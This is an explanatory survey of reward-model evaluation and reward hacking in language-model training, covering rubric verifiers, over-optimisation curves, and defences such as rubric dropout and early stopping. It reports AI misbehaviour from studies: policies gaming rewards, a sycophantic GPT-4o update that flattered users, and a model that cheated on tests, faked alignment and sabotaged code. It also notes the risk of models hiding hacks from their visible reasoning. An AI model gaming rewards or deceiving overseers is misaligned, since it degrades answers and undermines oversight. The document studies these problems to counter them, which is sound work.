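| Quality | Chat model, easy version | Reward model, easy version | Reward model, hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80.4% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| Helpfulness | 66.3% | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| Correctness | 69.4% | 72.6% | 51.5% |
| Coherence | 67.0% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| Complexity | 89.1% | 91.1% | 59.6% |
| Verbosity | 79.1% | 82.2% | 63.0% |

Preference training mainly improved the representation of harmlessness and added 2 to 5 points elsewhere. The high figures for complexity may not show that the models represent it. Five of the 16 models listed score exactly 90.9% on it in the easy version, which suggests that their probes always gave the most common label. A probe also shows only what information the representation contains, and a reward model's representation may contain information about an answer's wordiness that doesn't affect the score.

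Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models and used each for PPO. For every quality, the reward models' accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with the trained policy's win rate. This looks much better than the results for RewardBench 2, but the ten models differed only in size and in the amount of preference data used to train them. Almost any measure that improves with more data would correlate with win rate, so it's unclear whether accuracy on a particular quality predicts that quality in the policy.

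#### Finding the error

A PRM has to locate mistakes as well as detect them. ProcessBench gives a model a mathematics solution and asks for the first wrong step, or for a verdict that there isn't one. A simple solution might read:

1. Twelve boxes of 6 pencils hold 72 pencils.
2. Giving away 15 leaves 47.
3. Sharing those between two people gives 23.5 each.

The correct answer is step 2, since 72 − 15 is 57. Step 3 follows correctly from the wrong number in step 2, so a model that flags only step 3 detects that the solution contains an error but would penalize the wrong step.

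ProcessBench scores a PRM by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a PRM that approves every step scores 0. The share of steps a PRM judges correctly would be a misleading measure, because the same PRM would get 90% on a ten-step solution with one mistake. PRMBench labels individual steps and also covers subtler faults, such as redundant steps.

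A step can also be sound in an attempt that fails. *RLAnything* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers and act in simulated households, therefore tests its reward model both on judging the quality of each step and on predicting the final outcome. The step-quality labels come from a majority vote by a stronger language model, so the step-quality test measures agreement with that model.

#### Credit that an answer hasn't earned

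Overall accuracy can also hide false positives in rubric grading. Suppose answers typically meet nine of ten criteria. A verifier that marks every criterion as met agrees with a careful human 90% of the time, but its false-positive rate is 100%, because it gives credit every time a criterion is unmet. The policy would therefore get no extra reward for meeting the tenth. Developers need the false-positive rate for each criterion, since a verifier may reliably spot a missing dose and still accept any vague remark as a warning. One way to measure it is Fan and Yoon's deletion test, which removes the required content and checks whether the credit disappears.

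#### Answers from a changed policy

Even stable error rates can make a reward worse as the policy improves. Suppose a fact checker catches 90% of false sentences and wrongly flags 10% of true ones:

| False sentences per 100 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of penalties that are deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 | 7 | 79% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 16% |

Late in training, most penalties fall on true sentences, even if the checker is as accurate as before. Its error rates will probably also rise, because the policy learns to write the kinds of sentences that the checker misjudges. A single test before training can't detect either problem, so developers need to label fresh samples from later checkpoints.

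A reward model can also help identify unfamiliar answers. Wang and colleagues measured how far each answer's representation lay from clusters of labelled examples and left distant answers out of the PPO updates. GPT-4 preferred the resulting policy to the starting model in 62.5% of comparisons, against 57.4% for ordinary PPO and 54.3% for PPO with the same number of answers left out at random. The result is for one reward model and one training run.

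### Choosing a reward model from a leaderboard

Developers have good reason to reject a reward model that scores low on a benchmark. They can also reasonably use high scores to choose a model for best-of-N sampling on similar tasks, as long as they ignore small differences between scores. For example, RewardBench 2 has only 160 prompts for precise instructions, so a score of 66% on them has a margin of error of about 7 points.

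For RL, Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. The developer would apply that recipe to the same base model as the policy, with prompts like those in the planned training run. Before starting, it would also be sensible to sample several answers per prompt from the policy and have people compare a few hundred pairs. The developer can then check how often the reward model agrees with those people and how far apart its scores are. If the reward model scores steps or criteria, people should label those too. A benchmark score can't replace these checks, because the benchmark contains none of the policy's answers to the developer's own prompts.

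## Reward hacking and the methods against it

A reward can pass every check before training and still fail once training starts, because the policy moves towards whatever scores highest, including answers that nobody thought to check. One policy described earlier earned the maximum score from a process reward model with a single opening sentence, another padded its solutions with trivial steps, and others avoided factual errors by saying very little. These are cases of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

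### What counts as reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J(π) be the average reward that policy π earns. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and bedroom, no change that raises it can lower the true reward. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the other two cleaned. Roughly, a proxy can safely omit things only if their combined value is no greater than the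 value of any single thing it includes. A rubric that omits accuracy, relevance and brevity is unlikely to meet this condition.

Skalse and colleagues also prove that if a policy can be any random mixture of behaviours, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. By this standard, almost every reward used on a language model is hackable. This means that a harmful change is possible, but training may not find it.

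A second definition, from *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), compares what optimisation actually produces with a base policy, which for language models is usually the SFT model. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Because the base policy sets the threshold, a policy that improves less than hoped isn't hacking.

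Several other failures look similar. Suppose a rubric for questions about medicines gives credit for warning about bleeding:

- A model that omits the warning because it doesn't know that two drugs interact has made an honest error. It loses reward, so training works against the mistake.
- A model that warns about the drugs in its training prompts but not about new ones has overfitted. Its reward is high on the training prompts and low on others.
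- A model that adds "may cause bleeding" to every answer, even for drugs without that risk, is hacking the reward if the verifier gives credit. Its reward is high on new prompts too, but its answers are worse.
- A model that gives a correct warning in a longer answer has traded brevity for safety, which many users would accept.

The last two can be hard to tell apart without agreement on what makes a good answer. In the earlier science experiment, two judges disagreed on whether more complete but less focused answers were an improvement.

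### The over-optimisation curve

To measure how hacking develops, researchers need to know the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided collecting huge numbers of human labels by letting one reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked the gold score. For RL, the gain in gold score followed

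R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β depend on the proxy model's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1).

With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20:

| KL divergence | 4 | 20 | 60 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.45 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 0 |

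The gain reaches 81% of its maximum at a fifth of the peak's KL divergence and falls back to about that level at three times the peak's KL divergence. For any positive α and β, the gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Reward hacking can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall for DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The curve's exact formula is less certain than its shape, since a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The curve also doesn't help much in predicting the peak for a new reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 study found no explicit law for how the result depends on the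 amount of preference data.

### Faulty verifiers and incomplete rubrics

A rubric reward can go wrong because the verifier misapplies the criteria or because the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed their experiments to separate these causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they compared two runs that differed only in the verifier, which was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

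A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its mistakes were giving credit where the panel gave none.

#### The exploitation rate

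The team compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart and looked only at criteria that had just gained credit:

exploitation rate = Σ w · N · J / Σ w · N

The sums run over all prompts and criteria, and w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training verifier credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise, each is 0. If four criteria with weights 5, 3, 1 and 1 gain credit and the panel unanimously rejects the one with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

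| Training verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, most of the new credit late in training was for requirements that no panel member thought the answer met. The increase was similar when the medical run was repeated with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a larger policy didn't solve the problem.

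The rate can rise even if the policy doesn't exploit the verifier more, because it is a share of new credit. When genuine improvements run out, random changes in the verifier's verdicts make up more of that credit. HealthBench provides stronger evidence that quality suffered, since its physician-written rubrics were not used in training. The weak-verifier policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the strong-verifier policy kept improving until the end.

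#### How verifiers give undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and had GPT-5.4 describe why each verifier had been mistaken. The descriptions fell into three groups, illustrated here with the earlier question about warfarin and ibuprofen:

| Failure | Share | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a bleeding warning and advice to see a doctor, and the answer gives only the warning. |
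| Unstated content | 34.6% | The answer calls ibuprofen "not ideal", and the verifier infers a bleeding warning. |
| Loose match | 29.4% | The answer discusses drug interactions in general, and the verifier accepts this as the specific warning. |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. This suggests that a better verifier makes fewer mistakes without eliminating any particular kind. In a third of the mistakes, the verifier gave credit for a criterion that had several requirements when the answer met only some of them. Limiting each criterion to one requirement would prevent this.

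#### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running a panel of three large models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no verifier. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample ten answers o, and calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of [ log π(o | prompt) − log π(o | prompt, rubric) ] per token

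A token with a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it contributes −0.22 to Δ. As the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without being given it, Δ rises towards zero.

In all four runs, Δ correlated closely with the panel's score (0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 training steps of it. With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising long after both had peaked, so a developer watching only the reward would have had no reason to stop training.

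The signal cannot detect when the rubric's criteria are wrong, because both Δ and the panel's score depend on the rubric.

#### When judges put the rubric aside

To test the rubrics, the team had the panel compare trained and untrained models' answers with and without the rubrics. For the medical policy trained with the strong verifier, judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

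A preference for short answers could explain some of this result, but not the lower scores for correctness. A likely explanation is the way the rubrics were weighted. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that penalise something undesirable or require the judge to check whether a claim is true made up only 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims.

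The stronger verifier still helped. Judges scoring without the rubric rated the medical model 2.26 points lower overall after training with the weak verifier and 0.95 points lower after training with the strong one. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31 points. The evidence about rubric content is only correlational, and each configuration had a single training run. The ProRubric experiments described earlier suggest that the way criteria are added up also contributed, because changing it recovered some of the lost quality even when the criteria's wording stayed the same.

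### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up button

Reward hacking can happen without a rubric or an elaborate exploit. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubtful ideas and validated their anger. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also included fresher data and better use of memory, among other changes, so the new reward was probably not the only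 cause.

Adding a reward for user approval can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. Suppose the candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid answer scores higher on the main reward alone, but if the developer adds user approval with any weight above 0.5, the flattering answer has the higher total.

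OpenAI's checks before release didn't prevent the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, but measuring what users like has the same weakness in a trial as it does in a reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release evaluations included no specific test for sycophancy, and it launched the update because of the positive results.

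### From cheating on tests to wider misalignment

The damage described so far was limited to worse answers on the tasks that the reward covered. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (November 2025) reported that learning to hack can also change a model's behaviour elsewhere. They used either synthetic documents or prompts to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks. One trick makes a program exit with a success code before the tests can fail. They then trained the model with RL on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that were open to these tricks.

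The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals, pretended to be aligned, and tried to sabotage code when working as a programming agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

The researchers found three effective remedies:

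1. Prevent the model from hacking in the first place, for instance by closing the loopholes.
2. Use more varied situations in safety training, so that good behaviour isn't limited to chat.
3. Tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable. The model still cheats on the tests, but the cheating no longer spreads to other misbehaviour. The researchers call this inoculation prompting.

The third result probably occurs because cheating against instructions teaches the model that it is the kind of system that breaks rules, whereas doing the same thing with permission doesn't.

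The experiment shows that this kind of generalisation can occur, but it is weak evidence of how often it does, because the team supplied knowledge of the hacks and chose vulnerable environments. It also concerned deliberate cheating on software tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), argues that even seemingly harmless shortcuts can develop into deception and gaming of oversight. It's unclear whether this applies to a policy that has learned to pad medical answers, since it may never represent padding as cheating.

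The reasoning a model writes before answering often reveals a hack, but developers hesitate to reward or penalise that reasoning directly because the model may learn to leave the hack out of its reasoning while continuing to hack.

### KL penalties and ensembles

The oldest defence is the KL penalty, but a penalty strong enough to limit hacking can also limit learning, as it did in the medical rubric experiment described earlier.

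Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for leaving the base policy can guarantee an improvement in the true reward, and that a proxy with a stronger correlation needs a smaller penalty. Their theory favours the χ² (chi-squared) divergence over the KL divergence. For complete answers y, the two are:

KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1

The χ² penalty penalizes answers that the base policy almost never gives much more heavily than the KL penalty does. These are the answers for which a correlation measured on the base policy's answers is least informative. Suppose training raises the probability of a strange, high-scoring answer from 0.0001 to 0.1. This adds 0.69 to the KL sum and 100 to the χ² sum. Raising the probability of a common answer from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 0.42 to the KL sum and 1.2 to the χ² sum. Laidlaw and colleagues report that χ² penalties prevented hacking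 better than KL penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar control, and in RL from human feedback. They apply the penalty to the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes, and use an additional network to estimate how much these differ from the base policy's.

Another method is to train an ensemble of reward models and use, for example, the lowest of their scores. If three models give an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the reward is 0.2, so the policy can't gain from a flaw that only some of them share. But models trained on the same comparisons may all give long answers higher scores, and then the lowest score rises with length too. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) conclude that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed to score each answer.

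### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to get some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single verifier. At each training step, they randomly remove a fraction f of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three, and score each answer by the usual weighted share of the remaining criteria it meets. They use the same reduced rubric for all answers in a GRPO group, because scores based on different criteria would not be comparable. The verifier still checks every criterion in one call, so the method adds no verifier calls.

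Randomly removing criteria is meant to make it harder for the policy to depend on any single one. Suppose two answers beat their group's average by the same amount, one because of a single criterion and the other because of small leads on ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both leads halve on average, but the first disappears half the time, while the second usually stays within about a third of that average. The training signal is therefore noisier for narrow advantages than for broad ones.

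This explanation has a gap. Each prompt gets its own random selection, so a shortcut that works on every prompt, such as opening with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised", still earns reward on about half the prompts in a large batch. The average incentive changes only in scale, and much of the noise cancels out. Yang and colleagues describe the mechanism as an intuition that they haven't established.

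#### What dropout changed

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and graded answers to separate test prompts every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. Medical training led to tests on HealthBench-Hard, and science training to tests on ResearchQA, a set of research questions with rubrics. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, at their highest point and averaged over steps 400 to 600:

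| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout hardly changed the best medical score and mainly slowed the later decline. In science, the score fell by 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout and by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, so about three-quarters of the decline remained. The advantage persisted when training was extended to two passes through the data, which suggests that dropout does more than postpone the collapse by a few hundred steps.

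The gains were largest on criteria that need real content. Dropping half the criteria raised the share of HealthBench-Hard's context-awareness criteria met at step 600 from 31.3% to 44.0%. These criteria test whether an answer considers the person's situation. The share of communication criteria met barely changed, from 35.4% to 35.9%. Late in science training, every answer from the ordinary model reached the length limit, and many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

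More dropout isn't always better. Removing 60% of the criteria put the late medical average 0.5 points below that of ordinary training, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 50% dropout made no difference in medicine. POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the answers in a group differ, did worse than ordinary training, with a late average of 27.0, possibly because those are the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

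#### Near-duplicate criteria

Random dropout works poorly when several criteria reward the same thing. If three near-duplicates each have a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains 87.5% of the time and keeps rewarding the same behaviour. Block Dropout, a variant of the method, groups criteria with similar wording and removes each group as a unit. Yang and colleagues report that this improved the stronger judge's scores further in both subjects and at all three model sizes.

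Each condition had one training run, so small differences between dropout rates mean little. The experiments also test only part of the problem that Mahmoud and colleagues described. They show that dropout reduces undeserved credit from a weak verifier, but because the stronger judge also graded with rubrics, they don't show that judges without a rubric would prefer the resulting answers to the untrained model's.

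### Repairing the rubric

Dropout doesn't change a rubric's wording or fill its gaps. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for loopholes before training starts. One language model writes a deliberately bad answer that still meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work. In one example, the original rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that did so but placed it in Asia earned full marks.

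After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time across nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best alternative. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible defects without writing out the bad answers. On one of the benchmarks, the average number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the gain came mainly from better criteria.

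The team also trained three small policies with these rubrics, which gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The margins over the next best method were often small. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 33.6%, against 32.4% with the next best method. The team didn't track whether reward and quality diverged during training, and they describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect.

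Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric, which revises rubrics during training, also makes the verifier stricter about giving credit. The verifier scores whether an answer satisfies a criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, then uses the lowest of the three scores. An answer that sounds satisfactory but lacks the required content therefore earns little.

On PubMedQA, the full method beats ordinary GRPO by a large margin, but it beats the best of the other training algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. A second experiment suggests that the timing of the revisions matters. A new Qwen3-4B policy trained with the finished rubric scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.8, while a policy trained with a rubric revised during training scored 13.0. Rubrics adapted to one policy's late mistakes may work poorly for a policy that is just starting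 to train. Each result again comes from a single training run.

### Restricting the direction of training

Another defence leaves the reward unchanged and restricts how training can change the model's parameters. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) first fine-tune a model briefly on clean examples. They then use singular value decomposition, a matrix calculation, to find the main directions in which its parameters moved. During RL, they keep only the part of each update that follows those directions.

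The team tested the restriction on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using mathematics problems with a loophole planted in the prompt. The model trained with ordinary RL found the loophole within about 50 steps, despite a small KL penalty. The team also measured real ability by testing the models with the loophole removed. On this test, the ordinary model's score peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0 after two passes through the data. With the restriction, scores at that point were between 0.51 and 0.53, depending on how many directions it allowed.

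These results are striking, but they come from a preliminary study of one small model and one kind of loophole. To find its directions, the method needs trustworthy examples, which are easy to obtain for mathematics but harder for medical advice. It also assumes that the useful changes lie in those directions, so allowing too few directions could prevent the model from learning something new.

### Stopping on a held-out judge

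Several of these results leave open whether a developer could have avoided the damage simply by stopping sooner. The table compares ordinary training at its best checkpoint with each method's result late in training:

| Experiment | Ordinary training, best checkpoint | Ordinary training, late | With the countermeasure, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 50% dropout | 31.2 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 67.5 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
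| Mathematics with a loophole, restricted updates | 0.505 | 0 | 0.51–0.53 |

Stopping training at the right time would have matched or beaten dropout's late results and given nearly all the benefit of restricting updates. The comparison slightly favours stopping because it uses the same scores to choose the best checkpoint and to report the result. The methods can also work together. In science, the best checkpoint with dropout scored about 2 points higher than the best one without it.

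Early stopping depends on a judge that can detect when answer quality peaks, and a stronger model using the same rubric may miss that point. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel's rubric score was still improving near the end of training, although the panel preferred the starting model's answers when it judged without a rubric. Developers should therefore also run rubric-free comparisons between each checkpoint and the starting model, and have people review a sample of them. If developers use the same judge to choose among many checkpoints, rewards and settings, its score becomes another proxy, so they need a separate set of prompts and a different judge for the final evaluation.
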